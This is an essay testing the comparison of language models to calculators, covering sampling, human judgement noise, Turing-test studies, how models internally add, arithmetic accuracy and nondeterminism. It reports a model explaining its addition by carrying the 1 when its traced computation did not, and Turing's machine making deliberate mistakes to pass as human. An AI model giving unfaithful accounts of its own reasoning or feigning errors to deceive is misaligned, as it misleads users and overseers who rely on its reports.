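# Do language models reproduce human judgement as calculators reproduce human arithmetic?

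## The calculator comparison and what "human-like output" can mean

People often defend handing mental work to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by comparing it to a pocket calculator. They argue that calculators also took over work people had done in their heads, and that teachers worried then too, but schools eventually adapted. Critics reply that a calculator always returns the answer a careful person would have worked out, while a language model can give several different answers to the same question, none of which need match what a person would have judged.

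Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the comparison its best-known wording at Keio University in Tokyo in June 2023, when he called ChatGPT a new tool in education, "sort of like a calculator for words" (The Japan Times, 2023). He said that take-home essays would never be quite the same and that teaching and examining would have to change. *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) collects similar remarks from technology writers, from educators who want language models to become "like calculators for writing", and from researchers who call AI the calculator of the twenty-first-century classroom. In *Generative AI is not a ‘calculator for words’* (2025), the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro recalled a panel speaker who asked what the big deal was, since generative AI is like a calculator and "just a tool". But in an interview that The Singju Post transcribed,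 when the interviewer suggested that people had also let calculators do their thinking and had simply moved on to harder maths problems, Altman answered, "It's different." He said that some people use ChatGPT to avoid thinking, while others use it to think more than they ever have.

### Fixed rules and sampled words

Voinea and colleagues grant that calculators and language models can both help or harm learning, depending on how a student uses them. Their objection to the comparison starts from how the tools work. A calculator is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, and it operates in a closed system whose rules fix one verifiable result for each operation. A language model, as people ordinarily run it, is stochastic, meaning that chance plays a part and the same input can give different outputs. It also operates on ordinary language, where no rule fixes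 a single correct way to continue a sentence.

Chance enters when the software picks each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. After "She drank a cup of strong", the model might give "tea" a probability of 0.6 and "coffee" 0.35, and spread the last 0.05 over thousands of other tokens (the numbers are invented). If the software always took the likeliest token, the sentence would continue with "tea". Chatbots usually draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so roughly one run in three would continue with "coffee". A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the likeliest token. Every later token depends on that pick. This hardly matters for tea and coffee, but when the token is the first digit of an estimate,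 or the word "guilty", the rest of the answer can justify whichever token was picked.

Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, gives a small example in *LLMs are not calculators* (2025). He described a phone book program that lets users add and remove numbers, and asked the model GPT 5.1 whether adding a number and then removing it always leaves the book as it was. It does not: if the number was already there, adding it changes nothing and removing it deletes the original entry. On one run the model missed this case. On another it found the case, but only after listing conditions that it wrongly presented as sufficient. Two runs of a model that newer ones have since overtaken cannot tell anyone how common such disagreements are. They do show what the critics have in mind, and it is hard to imagine a pocket calculator doing the same with 888 ÷ 8, which is Rodriguez Louro's example of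 a question with one answer, 111. (Most of her other objections, about underpaid labour, water, energy and personal autonomy, concern the industry and its effects more than whether an answer matches a person's.)

Two further criticisms have less to do with chance. Anthony Bucci, whom the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in December 2023, pointed out that a calculator has well-defined uses and well-understood behaviour, while a chatbot's uses are open-ended and unspecified. Voinea and colleagues make a related point with a restaurant bill. A calculator can add the items and divide the total among friends, but it cannot decide which items to include or work out why division is the right operation. The person frames the problem and interprets the result, and the calculator does only the arithmetic. A language model can do all three. This seems a more serious problem for the comparison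 than randomness, because if the judgement in a calculation always stayed with the person, fifty years of calculators offer no precedent for handing judgement over.

Eldin Milak, a linguist at Curtin University, defends the phrase "calculator for words" in ScienceAlert. He accepts that calculators, unlike chatbots, have no built-in biases and make no mistakes, but he argues that people also calculate which sequence of words will sound right, mostly without noticing. English speakers say "salt and pepper" rather than "pepper and salt", and "strong tea" rather than "powerful tea". Linguists call these habitual pairings collocations, and people learn them by encountering them often. According to Milak, language models have turned this calculation into a formal procedure.

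Milak is right that working from probabilities does not by itself set a language model apart from a human speaker, a point critics tend to skip. But his defence covers only the choice of words. "Strong tea" is correct because people say it, whereas 888 ÷ 8 would still be 111 if everyone said 112. For many of the questions people ask chatbots, either the correct answer is similarly independent of what people say, or it is unclear what would make an answer correct. Milak himself concludes only that the programs are always just calculating and that nobody should mistake them for more.

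### The argument in steps

Put as an argument about delegation, which here means letting a tool's answer stand in for one's own work or judgement, the critics' case runs:

1. A person may hand a task over to a tool if the tool gives the answer that a competent person would have given.
2. A calculator does this for arithmetic.
3. A language model does not do this for judgement, because its answers vary from run to run and need not match what a competent person would have judged.
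4. So handing judgement to a language model differs from handing arithmetic to a calculator, and the success of calculators is no reason to allow it.

Step 1 uses "if" rather than "only if", so it gives one good reason for handing a task over without ruling out others. According to steps 2 and 3, that reason applies to calculators but not to language models. Some other reason might still apply to language models. Concluding that people should *not* hand judgement to a language model requires the stronger premise that nothing except matching a competent person could justify it.

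That stronger premise is open to doubt wherever someone can check the result. Jackson borrows a distinction from computer science between the work of finding an answer and the work of checking one. An example is finding which variables must be true for a logical formula such as "P and (not P or Q)" to be true. With N variables there are 2<sup>N</sup> combinations to try, so thirty variables give over a billion, but checking a proposed combination only takes plugging it in. If a language model proposes one that works, it doesn't matter whether a person would have come up with it or whether the next run would propose another. Jackson cautions that an answer can also be wrong because of what it leaves out, and omissions are hard to check.

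Step 3 conflates the complaint that a model's answers vary with the complaint that they are wrong. A faulty calculator that returned 112 instead of 111 for 888 ÷ 8 every time would be deterministic but useless. Likewise, even if engineers removed all the randomness from a language model, they would still not know whether its one remaining answer was any good.

Calculators and language models are both compared with the answer a competent person would give. For a division, there is only one such answer. But two experienced judges may well decide the same criminal case differently, and a teacher may well grade the same essay differently in March and June. If competent people's answers vary, a tool whose answers vary is not obviously worse than they are. How far this defends the language model depends on how widely people's answers vary on the task in question, and where those answers centre.

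### Variation and bias

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, wrote the 2021 book *Noise* about this scatter. An excerpt, *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, opens with teams of friends at a shooting range. One team's shots cluster tightly around the bull's-eye. Another team's shots cluster just as tightly in the wrong place, so anyone could predict where its next shot would land. Kahneman and his co-authors call this kind of error "bias" and unwanted scatter "noise".

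An invented example distinguishes the quantities that matter when comparing people with machines. Two teachers, a language model and a crude formula that counts long words each mark the same essay three times, far enough apart for the teachers to forget it. An examining board has set the correct mark at 60 out of 100.

| Marker | First mark | Second mark | Third mark | Average | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
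| Teacher A | 62 | 66 | 64 | 64 | 4 too high |
| Teacher B | 50 | 54 | 52 | 52 | 8 too low |
| Language model | 69 | 71 | 70 | 70 | 10 too high |
| Word-counting formula | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 15 too low |

Teacher A's marks for the same essay range over four points, and so do Teacher B's. This is *within-person variation*, the differences between one person's answers to the same question on different occasions. The teachers' averages lie twelve points apart, which is *between-person variation*, the differences between different people's answers. The language model's marks range over two points, so its *run-to-run variation*, the differences between its answers to identical input, is smaller than either teacher's within-person variation. *Bias* is the distance between the average answer and the correct one. The model's bias is larger than either teacher's, and the formula, which gives the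 same mark every time, has the largest bias.

The mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between each mark and the correct one. It equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which is the average squared distance of the marks from their own average. This comes to 16 + 2.7 = 18.7 for Teacher A and 100 + 0.7 = 100.7 for the model. If the model returned 70 every time, its error would still be 100, so nearly all of its error is not due to chance. Averaging its three runs also gives 70, which leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging the two teachers gives 58, closer to the correct mark than either of them, because one marks too high and the other too low.

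Without an examining board or some other way to settle the correct mark, we could not fill in the bias column, but we could still measure the variation. Many judgements that people might want to hand over to a model lack a settled correct answer, so it is much harder to establish that a model is biased than that it varies.

Between-person variation in human judgement can be large. In their summary of *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein cite a study of judges in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years on average. They distinguish three sources of noise. Some judges are harsher than others across the board (level noise). A judge's decisions also shift with mood and fatigue (occasion noise, which is within-person variation). Finally, judges rank the same cases differently (pattern noise), because one is hard on repeat offenders, for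 example, and another on those who harm the vulnerable. Pattern noise is the largest source in many settings. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and Sibony, Sibony describes an investment firm that gave all its analysts the same figures for one company. Any two analysts' valuations differed by 44 percent on average.

Not all such differences are errors. Sibony insists on the word "unwanted" in the definition because people sometimes want a variety of views. Two readers who disagree about a novel, for example, don't need to settle the matter, whereas two doctors who give the same patient different diagnoses cannot both be right.

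Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein assumed in 2021 that machines have no noise, because an algorithm gives the same outputs for the same inputs. They thought this was a large part of why algorithms often do better than people. They worried instead about bias, which a program can pick up from its data. A language model that samples its words can have both bias and noise. The older case for replacing human judges with formulas therefore does not apply to it, at least until someone has measured how much its outputs vary.

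### Four senses of "human-like"

Defenders of language models often say that the output is human-like, and critics often deny it. The term can express at least four different claims. Suppose a language model marks an essay and writes a comment underneath.

- **Indistinguishability:** an observer cannot tell the output from a person's. The comment reads as if a teacher had written it.
- **Competence:** the output is the answer that a competent person would give. The mark is the one a good teacher would have settled on.
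- **Spread:** repeated answers scatter as people's answers do. If the model marks the essay fifty times, its marks look like those of fifty teachers, with the same middle and the same range.
- **Responsiveness:** the output responds to the considerations that people respond to. The mark drops when someone takes out the best argument, and stays put when someone changes the name at the top.

Output can be human-like in one of these senses and not in the others. A model can write a charming comment on an essay and give it an absurd mark. It can also give a typical essay the right mark without responding to anything in the text, because most essays deserve about that mark.

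A calculator is human-like only in its competence. Nobody would mistake an instant ten-digit quotient for a person's work, and the answers don't vary as those of thirty tired schoolchildren would, but no one complains about either difference. Step 1 of the argument requires the answer a competent person would have given, so evidence that a language model is human-like in some other sense does not meet that requirement. Most of the publicity, however, has gone to whether a model's output can be distinguished from a person's.

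### What the Turing tests found

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. According to *Who are you?* (2026), his criterion was whether the questioner would guess wrong as often as in a parlour game where a man pretends to be a woman. The familiar figures of five minutes and 70 percent come from his separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

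*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first circulated in 2025, reports the best-known modern version of the test. A questioner exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They produced 1,023 usable games. Some models were only briefly told to convince the questioner that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that the questioners were paying attention. In a later round with 205 people, games lasted fifteen minutes and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which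 OpenAI had withdrawn.

The table gives the share of games in which the questioner took the machine for the person. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
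| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

With the persona, people could not reliably pick out the human, and against GPT-4.5 they did clearly worse than guessing. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, found a similar result in Finnish, where they had expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because the language has less training text than English and a wide gap between formal and spoken usage. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Colloquial spelling misled them most. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out that judges can get it right about two times in three, but the results give no sign of the failure that Segersven and Henttonen had predicted. Machines were less convincing in speech in *Human or Machine?* (2026), where listeners took the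 best system for a human 37.8 percent of the time in English, compared with 86.7 percent for real speakers.

It is therefore well established that models with suitable instructions can be indistinguishable from people in short written conversations, but this is very little evidence of competence. Questioners tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of the five-minute games and made small talk in 61 percent. When they did look at knowledge, ignorance counted in favour of a partner being human, and reasons such as "they didn't know something that any AI should know" tended to go with correct verdicts. Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, explained that the models won because they made mistakes as a human would. Hiding the right answer can help a model win this game, but it is no use to a person who wants an essay marked or a dose worked out. Passing for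 *some* person is also a much weaker achievement than giving the answer that the particular person handing over the task would have given.

Passing the Turing test also doesn't show that a model's answers are distributed as people's are. If GPT-4.5's messages had been statistically identical to those of the human partners, questioners would have chosen it as the human half the time. They chose it 73 percent of the time overall. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that the test measures how well a partner fits the questioner's idea of a human, and a machine can fit that idea better than real people do.

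Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tested this directly. They collected written answers from people and from GPT models to short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings, then showed judges one human and one machine answer to the same story, one after the other. The judges had to pick out the human answer or, in another version of the task, the machine answer. On a scale where zero means guessing, people looking for the human answer scored 1.10 against GPT-4 and only 0.27 against GPT-5. GPT-5 scored about 2 when it acted as the judge. A simple statistical classifier, using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation, separated GPT-5's answers from the human ones with 92.5 percent accuracy, down from 98.3 percent for GPT-4. The texts therefore differed in ways that human judges mostly missed. This shows that a reader's failure to notice a difference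 is poor evidence that none exists, although it does not show that the answers differed in substance, since typing errors and punctuation are surface features.

Testing responsiveness requires a different kind of experiment. To find out whether the same features affect a model's judgements and people's, a researcher has to change one feature of a case, hold the rest fixed, and see whether both sets of answers change in the same way. A free conversation about someone's weekend doesn't provide that control. Jones and Bergen systematically varied only GPT-4.5's instructions, and adding a paragraph about slang and shyness raised its score from 36 percent to 73 percent.

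## Adding two numbers: a person, a pocket calculator and a language model

People who did arithmetic for a living made mistakes, which complicates step 2 of the critics' argument, that a calculator gives the answer a competent person would have given. Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was the name of their job. Normcore Tech's *Why are we using LLMs as calculators?* (2024) traces the work back to Rome, where administrators and slaves did household accounts by hand, and to revolutionary France, where the government hired human computers to draw up large tables of logarithms. The French organisers split the work so finely that most of the staff only had to add and subtract. Charles Babbage, the English designer of calculating machines, later reported that nine in ten of these people knew no other arithmetic, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than colleagues who knew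 more.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 paper that proposed the imitation game, Turing explained the electronic computer as a machine that can carry out any operation a human computer could. A human computer was a clerk whose job was only to follow fixed rules, with "no authority to deviate from them". The clerk has unlimited paper and a book of rules, which someone changes whenever he starts a new job. In the machine, a store replaces the paper, a table of instructions replaces the book, and a control unit makes the machine follow the instructions in the right order.

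The same paper includes a sample conversation in which the questioner asks an imagined machine to add 34957 and 70764. The machine pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct total is 105721. Turing does not comment on the mistake there, though it is easy to reconstruct. In the tens column, 5 and 6 and the 1 carried from the units make 12, so a clerk should write 2 and carry 1 into the hundreds, where 9 + 7 + 1 makes 17. Anyone who forgets that carry gets 16, writes 6, and ends up with 105621.

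Later in the paper, Turing considers the objection that a questioner could identify the machine by its accuracy at arithmetic. He replies that a machine programmed for the imitation game would make mistakes on purpose. In that game, the wrong answer 105621 after half a minute is better than the correct answer 105721 given instantly. Turing also remarks that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by being slow and inaccurate at sums.

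### Three ways to add 36 and 59

A child who adds 36 and 59 on paper starts with the units. Six and nine make 15, so she writes 5 and carries 1. Three, five and the carried 1 make 9, and the answer is 95.

A calculator, as Normcore Tech describes it, converts the keys into binary numbers, holds them in memory registers until the user presses an operation key, and adds them with a built-in circuit. Binary numbers have columns for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and each column holds a 0 or a 1:

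```
   0100100   (36)
 + 0111011   (59)
 = 1011111   (95)
```

In each column the circuit counts the ones, including any carried in. It outputs 1 if the count is odd, and it carries 1 to the left if the count is two or more. In this sum the circuit carries only once, from the 32s column to the 64s. The child had to carry from the units column, but here that column holds a 0 and a 1, so it produces no carry.

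Many pocket calculators instead store each decimal digit separately as a group of four binary digits. This is closer to the schoolbook method, except that the circuit adds an extra 6 whenever a column goes over nine, which children aren't taught to do. Six and nine make 15, or 1111 in binary, which is too big for one decimal digit. Adding 6 gives 21, or 10101, which leaves 0101 (5) in the units group and carries a 1 to the tens, as the child did.

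Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, works differently again. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of how it completes "36+59=". They trained a second network, easier to interpret, to imitate parts of the model. Many of this network's units, which they call features, respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

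Researchers who traced a language model adding 36 and 59 found parallel paths. An approximate path combined features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" into a feature for a sum near 92. An exact path combined features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 into one for a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The exact path works like the table of single-digit sums that most schoolchildren memorise, but nothing in the trace corresponds to carrying a 1.

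Since the legible network is only a stand-in for the model, the researchers checked their account by interfering with the model itself. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, keeping the tens digit but taking the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The account therefore seems broadly right but incomplete.

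The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in text where no sum was written out. In one list of references, the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

They also asked the model how it had arrived at 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The trace for this conversation contained the same features as before. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition by separate routes. Its training rewarded whatever internal process produced right answers, while its explanations imitate the ones people write, and people write about carrying. This matters well beyond arithmetic, because a reader who sees a correct answer followed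 by a familiar method will naturally assume that the method produced the answer. (People don't always carry either. Plenty of adults would work this sum out as 36 + 60 − 1.)

### Sums in other models

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, have since found a related mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It does not move six places round a circle, although earlier work had shown that language models represent the months in one. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in one part of one layer, do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

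To test this, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the model's internal state from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. If the model had been moving round a circle of months, the copied state should have made it output a month. In over 60 percent of cases the model output the predicted number, such as 14, or that number plus 100, and it never output a month.

Goodfire, the company where some of these researchers work, explains the neurons' addition more plainly in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The model represents a number by its remainders after division by several other numbers, each as a position on its own circle. For 36 and 59, the remainders after dividing by 2 are 0 and 1, which add to 1. After dividing by 5, they are 1 and 4, which add to 5 and wrap round to 0. After dividing by 10, they are 6 and 9, which add to 15 and wrap round to 5. On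 the circle for 100, the answer is 95 itself. That last circle would be enough if the model could read it precisely, but Goodfire's researchers suspect that neighbouring numbers blur together there and the smaller circles help to tell them apart. Subhash, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, compares a similar process to adding angles on a clock face. As in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the answer comes from combining a rough estimate of size with some exact information about remainders.

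*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a mechanism like this justifies trust in sums that nobody has tested, as long as the model keeps using the mechanism and the mechanism keeps controlling the output. Those conditions matter, because Llama answered only 82 percent of the questions about months correctly (for intervals of up to a year), and most of its errors came where the answer ran past December. Feucht and colleagues examined the model's internal computation on questions it had got wrong. In 63 percent of their interventions, they found that it had computed the right sum but failed to convert it into the right month. A calculator also has to convert its result, from binary to decimal, but engineers designed that step and can check it.

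Multiplication takes more steps than addition. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) reports that models favour splitting a product into easier parts, as when 47 × 36 becomes 47 × 30 plus 47 × 6. Schools teach long multiplication on the same principle. But *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes older models for which the first digit of a product was easier to get right than the last. People find the last digit easier, because 7 × 6 is 42 and so 47 × 36 must end in 2, whereas the first digit depends on nearly the whole calculation.

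### How often the models are right

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add pairs of random numbers, with 100 pairs at every length from one digit to a hundred, and told them to write just the answer. Without a program to help, every model's accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers got longer, and most were already making mistakes at twenty digits.

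Most of the mistakes were of two kinds. Either the model misaligned the two numbers by a few places, or it made a carrying error, carrying a 1 from a column that added up to 9 or failing to carry from one that added up to 10. These two kinds account for 88 percent of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 63 percent of GPT-5's and 92 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The carrying errors behaved as if they were independent of each other. If a model gets each column that adds up to 9 or 10 wrong with probability *p*, it gets a sum with *n* such columns right with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* were, say, 2 percent, the model would have an 82 percent chance of getting a sum with ten such columns right, and a 55 percent chance with thirty.

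People also forget to carry, but in a different pattern. The carry missing from Turing's sum came from a column that added up to 12, which is not a borderline case. A person on paper works from right to left and knows what to carry before writing the next digit. A language model writes its answer from left to right and has to anticipate carries from columns it has not reached, which probably explains why it has so much trouble with borderline cases. The sideways slips have an even less human source. GPT-5's software cuts long numbers into tokens of three digits, and the model was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three digits.

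Multiplying without written working is harder because the model has to keep partial results while it produces later digits. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes small models, with two to twelve layers, that researchers trained for the task in the standard way. All of them got less than 1% of products of two four-digit numbers right. But the large commercial models have improved very quickly. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, asked models for 1,000 such products and required immediate answers, without a program or written steps. GPT-5.2 got a third of them right, and GPT-5.5 got nearly all.

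In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave much smaller models an easier test of 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four digits.

| Model | Products | Correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | up to 3 × 4 digits | 25.0% | Bolton and colleagues |
| Gemma-4-E2B | up to 3 × 4 digits | 28.8% | Bolton and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-2B | up to 3 × 4 digits | 56.4% | Bolton and colleagues |
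| GPT-5.2 | 4 × 4 digits | 33.2% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4 × 4 digits | 90.6% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 × 4 digits | 98.5% | Baherwani and colleagues |

*LLM Mental Math*, an informal test with seven multiplications repeated five times each, points the same way. In its June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right, including products of two nine-digit numbers, while Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10. (The nine-digit problem was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, a well-known curiosity that the models may have met in training.)

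The two larger studies also separate chance from error. Bolton and colleagues had the software always take the most likely token, with no random draw, and Qwen3.5-2B still got almost half its products wrong. Baherwani and colleagues left random sampling on, and GPT-5.5 was right 98.5 percent of the time. When a model gives the correct digit a probability close to 1, drawing at random makes hardly any difference. For this task, at least, the randomness that critics worry about matters much less than which digits the model makes probable.

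Qwen's wrong answers were also strange. On average they were only 1.1 percent away from the correct product. When the tens digit was wrong, it still matched the correct digit in being odd or even in 93 percent of cases, compared with the 44 percent that guessing would give. Forgetting to carry a 1, by contrast, turns an odd digit even or an even digit odd. Bolton and colleagues connect the pattern with remainders. A model that represents numbers partly by their remainder after division by 2 could get that remainder right and still get the digit wrong. They did not find the effect in the Llama and Gemma models, though those were wrong so often that it might not have shown.

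Much of this hardly matters in everyday use, because chatbots often hand larger calculations to a program. In Bie and colleagues' experiment, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code usually wrote a few lines of Python and did far better on long sums than the same model without that ability. It failed when it skipped the program or miscopied the program's correct answer. A person with a pocket calculator can fail in the same ways, by not using it or by misreading the display.

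### Same function, different procedure

The neuroscientist David Marr set out the standard way to make such comparisons in his 1982 book *Vision*. He distinguished three ways to describe a system that processes information: by what it computes and why, by the procedure and notation it uses, and by the physical parts that carry out the procedure. His example was a supermarket cash register. A child adding from right to left and the register's circuits may follow the same procedure in different materials, or they may follow different procedures and still both compute addition.

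In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned this into a standard for computer models of the mind. A program is *weakly equivalent* to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if it also follows the same steps, built from the same basic operations. Outputs alone cannot establish strong equivalence, so researchers look at side effects of the procedure, such as how long different problems take and which mistakes occur. The thirty-second pause and missing carry of Turing's machine were faked evidence of this kind.

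By that standard, a binary calculator is not strongly equivalent to a schoolchild, because carrying doesn't noticeably slow it down and it never misses a carry. Claude 3.5 Haiku isn't either, whatever it replied when the researchers asked. A calculator isn't quite weakly equivalent to any actual person, since actual people sometimes answer 105621. It gives the answers that Turing's human computer would give by following the rule without ever making a mistake, though perhaps no such person has existed.

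Turing distinguished two sorts of mistake. An *error of functioning* happens when a fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An *error of conclusion* happens when the output, read as a statement, is false. A clerk who drops a carry makes something like an error of functioning, because he was trying to follow the rule and failed. When Qwen3.5-2B gets a product wrong, usually every operation inside the model ran as it should, so the mistake is an error of conclusion. A calculator's designers try to ensure that it makes errors of conclusion only when it malfunctions, and they succeed for whole numbers that fit on the display.

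### Where calculators go wrong

Beyond those numbers they often don't. Hans-J. Boehm, who worked on the calculator app for Android phones, explained the problem in *Small-data computing* (2017). Calculators conventionally use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits, records where the decimal point goes, and rounds off the rest.

A calculator that keeps ten digits stores the square root of 2, which begins 1.41421356237 and never ends, as 1.414213562. Squaring the stored number gives 1.99999999894…, which the calculator rounds to 1.999999999 instead of 2. The error can also be as large as the correct answer. In 10,000,000,000 + 1 − 10,000,000,000, the first step gives 10,000,000,001, which has eleven digits. The calculator drops the last digit, so after the subtraction it shows 0 instead of 1. Real calculators often keep a few hidden digits, which keeps many of these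 errors from showing, but similar errors still appear in larger or longer calculations.

Szpiro (2006), in *The Secret Life of Numbers*, writes that such errors happen all the time and that people hardly ever notice. When people do notice, according to *Toward an API for the real numbers* (2020), which discusses a later paper of Boehm's, those who aren't experts tend to take them for bugs. In Turing's terms they are errors of conclusion. The circuit did what its designers built it to do, and it will give the same wrong answer every time. (Similar rounding inside the computers that run a language model has a less tidy effect, and can make its answers vary.)

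A clerk working to ten figures by hand would also have written 1.999999999, so the calculator has reproduced the clerk's arithmetic, including the rounding error. But a person who knows what a square root is would answer 2 without calculating anything, and the calculator has not reproduced that. Even in arithmetic, then, "the answer a competent person would have given" can mean either the result of following a procedure or the answer of someone who understands the question.

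Hackaday's *how hard is it to write a calculator app* (2025) explains that in Boehm's solution for Android, each operation receives the accuracy required of its result and calculates how accurate its inputs must be. To show ten correct digits of the square of √2, the app computes the root to more than ten. This method guarantees that the displayed digits are correct, but it has no general way to tell a very small number from zero. Without further tricks, 1 − 1 could appear as 0.000000000, which is correct but not how a person would write it.

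The premise that calculators reproduce human arithmetic therefore holds within a limited scope, but not because calculators work the way people do. The binary circuit carries in different columns than a person would, and Boehm's method computes digits that nobody asked for, but neither difference counts against the answers. Addition has an agreed rule that fixes the total, whether a clerk, a circuit or a language model does the sum, and being competent at addition just means getting that total. A language model that reliably gets it is competent on the same grounds as a calculator, however odd its internal process. Getting it 56 percent of the time is not enough, even if the model gives a convincing description of carrying the 1.

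The rule also lets people catch a wrong answer without trusting whoever produced it. Clerks used to check long sums by casting out nines, which means adding up the digits of each number and keeping the remainder after division by 9. The digits of 34957 add up to 28, which leaves 1, and those of 70764 add up to 24, which leaves 6, so the correct total must leave 1 + 6 = 7. The digits of 105621 add up to 15, which leaves 6, so the answer from Turing's machine is wrong.

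## One prompt sent to one model a thousand times

Random sampling hardly affected GPT-5.5's multiplication, because the model gave the correct digits probabilities close to 1. Most prompts leave more room for chance, and how much room depends partly on the temperature. At each step, a language model gives every token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

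*p<sub>i</sub>* = e<sup>*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*</sup> / (e<sup>*z*<sub>1</sub>/*T*</sup> + e<sup>*z*<sub>2</sub>/*T*</sup> + … + e<sup>*z<sub>n</sub>*/*T*</sup>)

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score of token *i*, *T* is the temperature, *n* is the number of tokens, and e is about 2.718. The exponentials turn every score into a positive number, and dividing each one by their total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

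Suppose only three tokens could follow "She drank a cup of strong", and the model scores "tea" at 2, "coffee" at 1 and "cider" at 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so "tea" gets 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5 percent. At temperature 0.5, the scores are divided by 0.5, which doubles them to 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and "tea" gets 86.7 percent.

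| Token | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 99.995% |
| coffee | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0.005% |
| cider | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0.0000002% |

In a thousand runs at temperature 1, about 245 would continue with "coffee". At temperature 0.1, only about one run in 22,000 would. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the token with the highest score. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, only how far apart their probabilities lie. (Some researchers raise it to imitate the variety among people, but this only flattens the model's own preferences.)

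Even the random draw can be repeatable. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. In practice, a language model can still give different outputs for the same prompt with the temperature set to 0 or the seed fixed, although in theory either should make it deterministic.

### Rounding and other people's requests

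The reason is rounding, which also made the calculator lose a 1 when it computed 10,000,000,000 + 1 − 10,000,000,000. When a computer rounds after each step, the order of the steps can change the result:

```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1
```

The number 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line, adding it to 0.1 uses up the available digits, and the 0.1 disappears. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Horace He gives this example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. He also took eight numbers that add up to zero, shuffled and added them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals, all tiny.

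A pocket calculator adds numbers in the order someone types them, so it repeats its rounding errors exactly. With a language model on a shared server, the order depends on how busy the server is. The server processes several users' requests in a batch to keep all parts of its chips working. Each part of a chip can do whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but some parts would sit idle when it is small. The software then splits single sums among several parts, which changes the order of addition.

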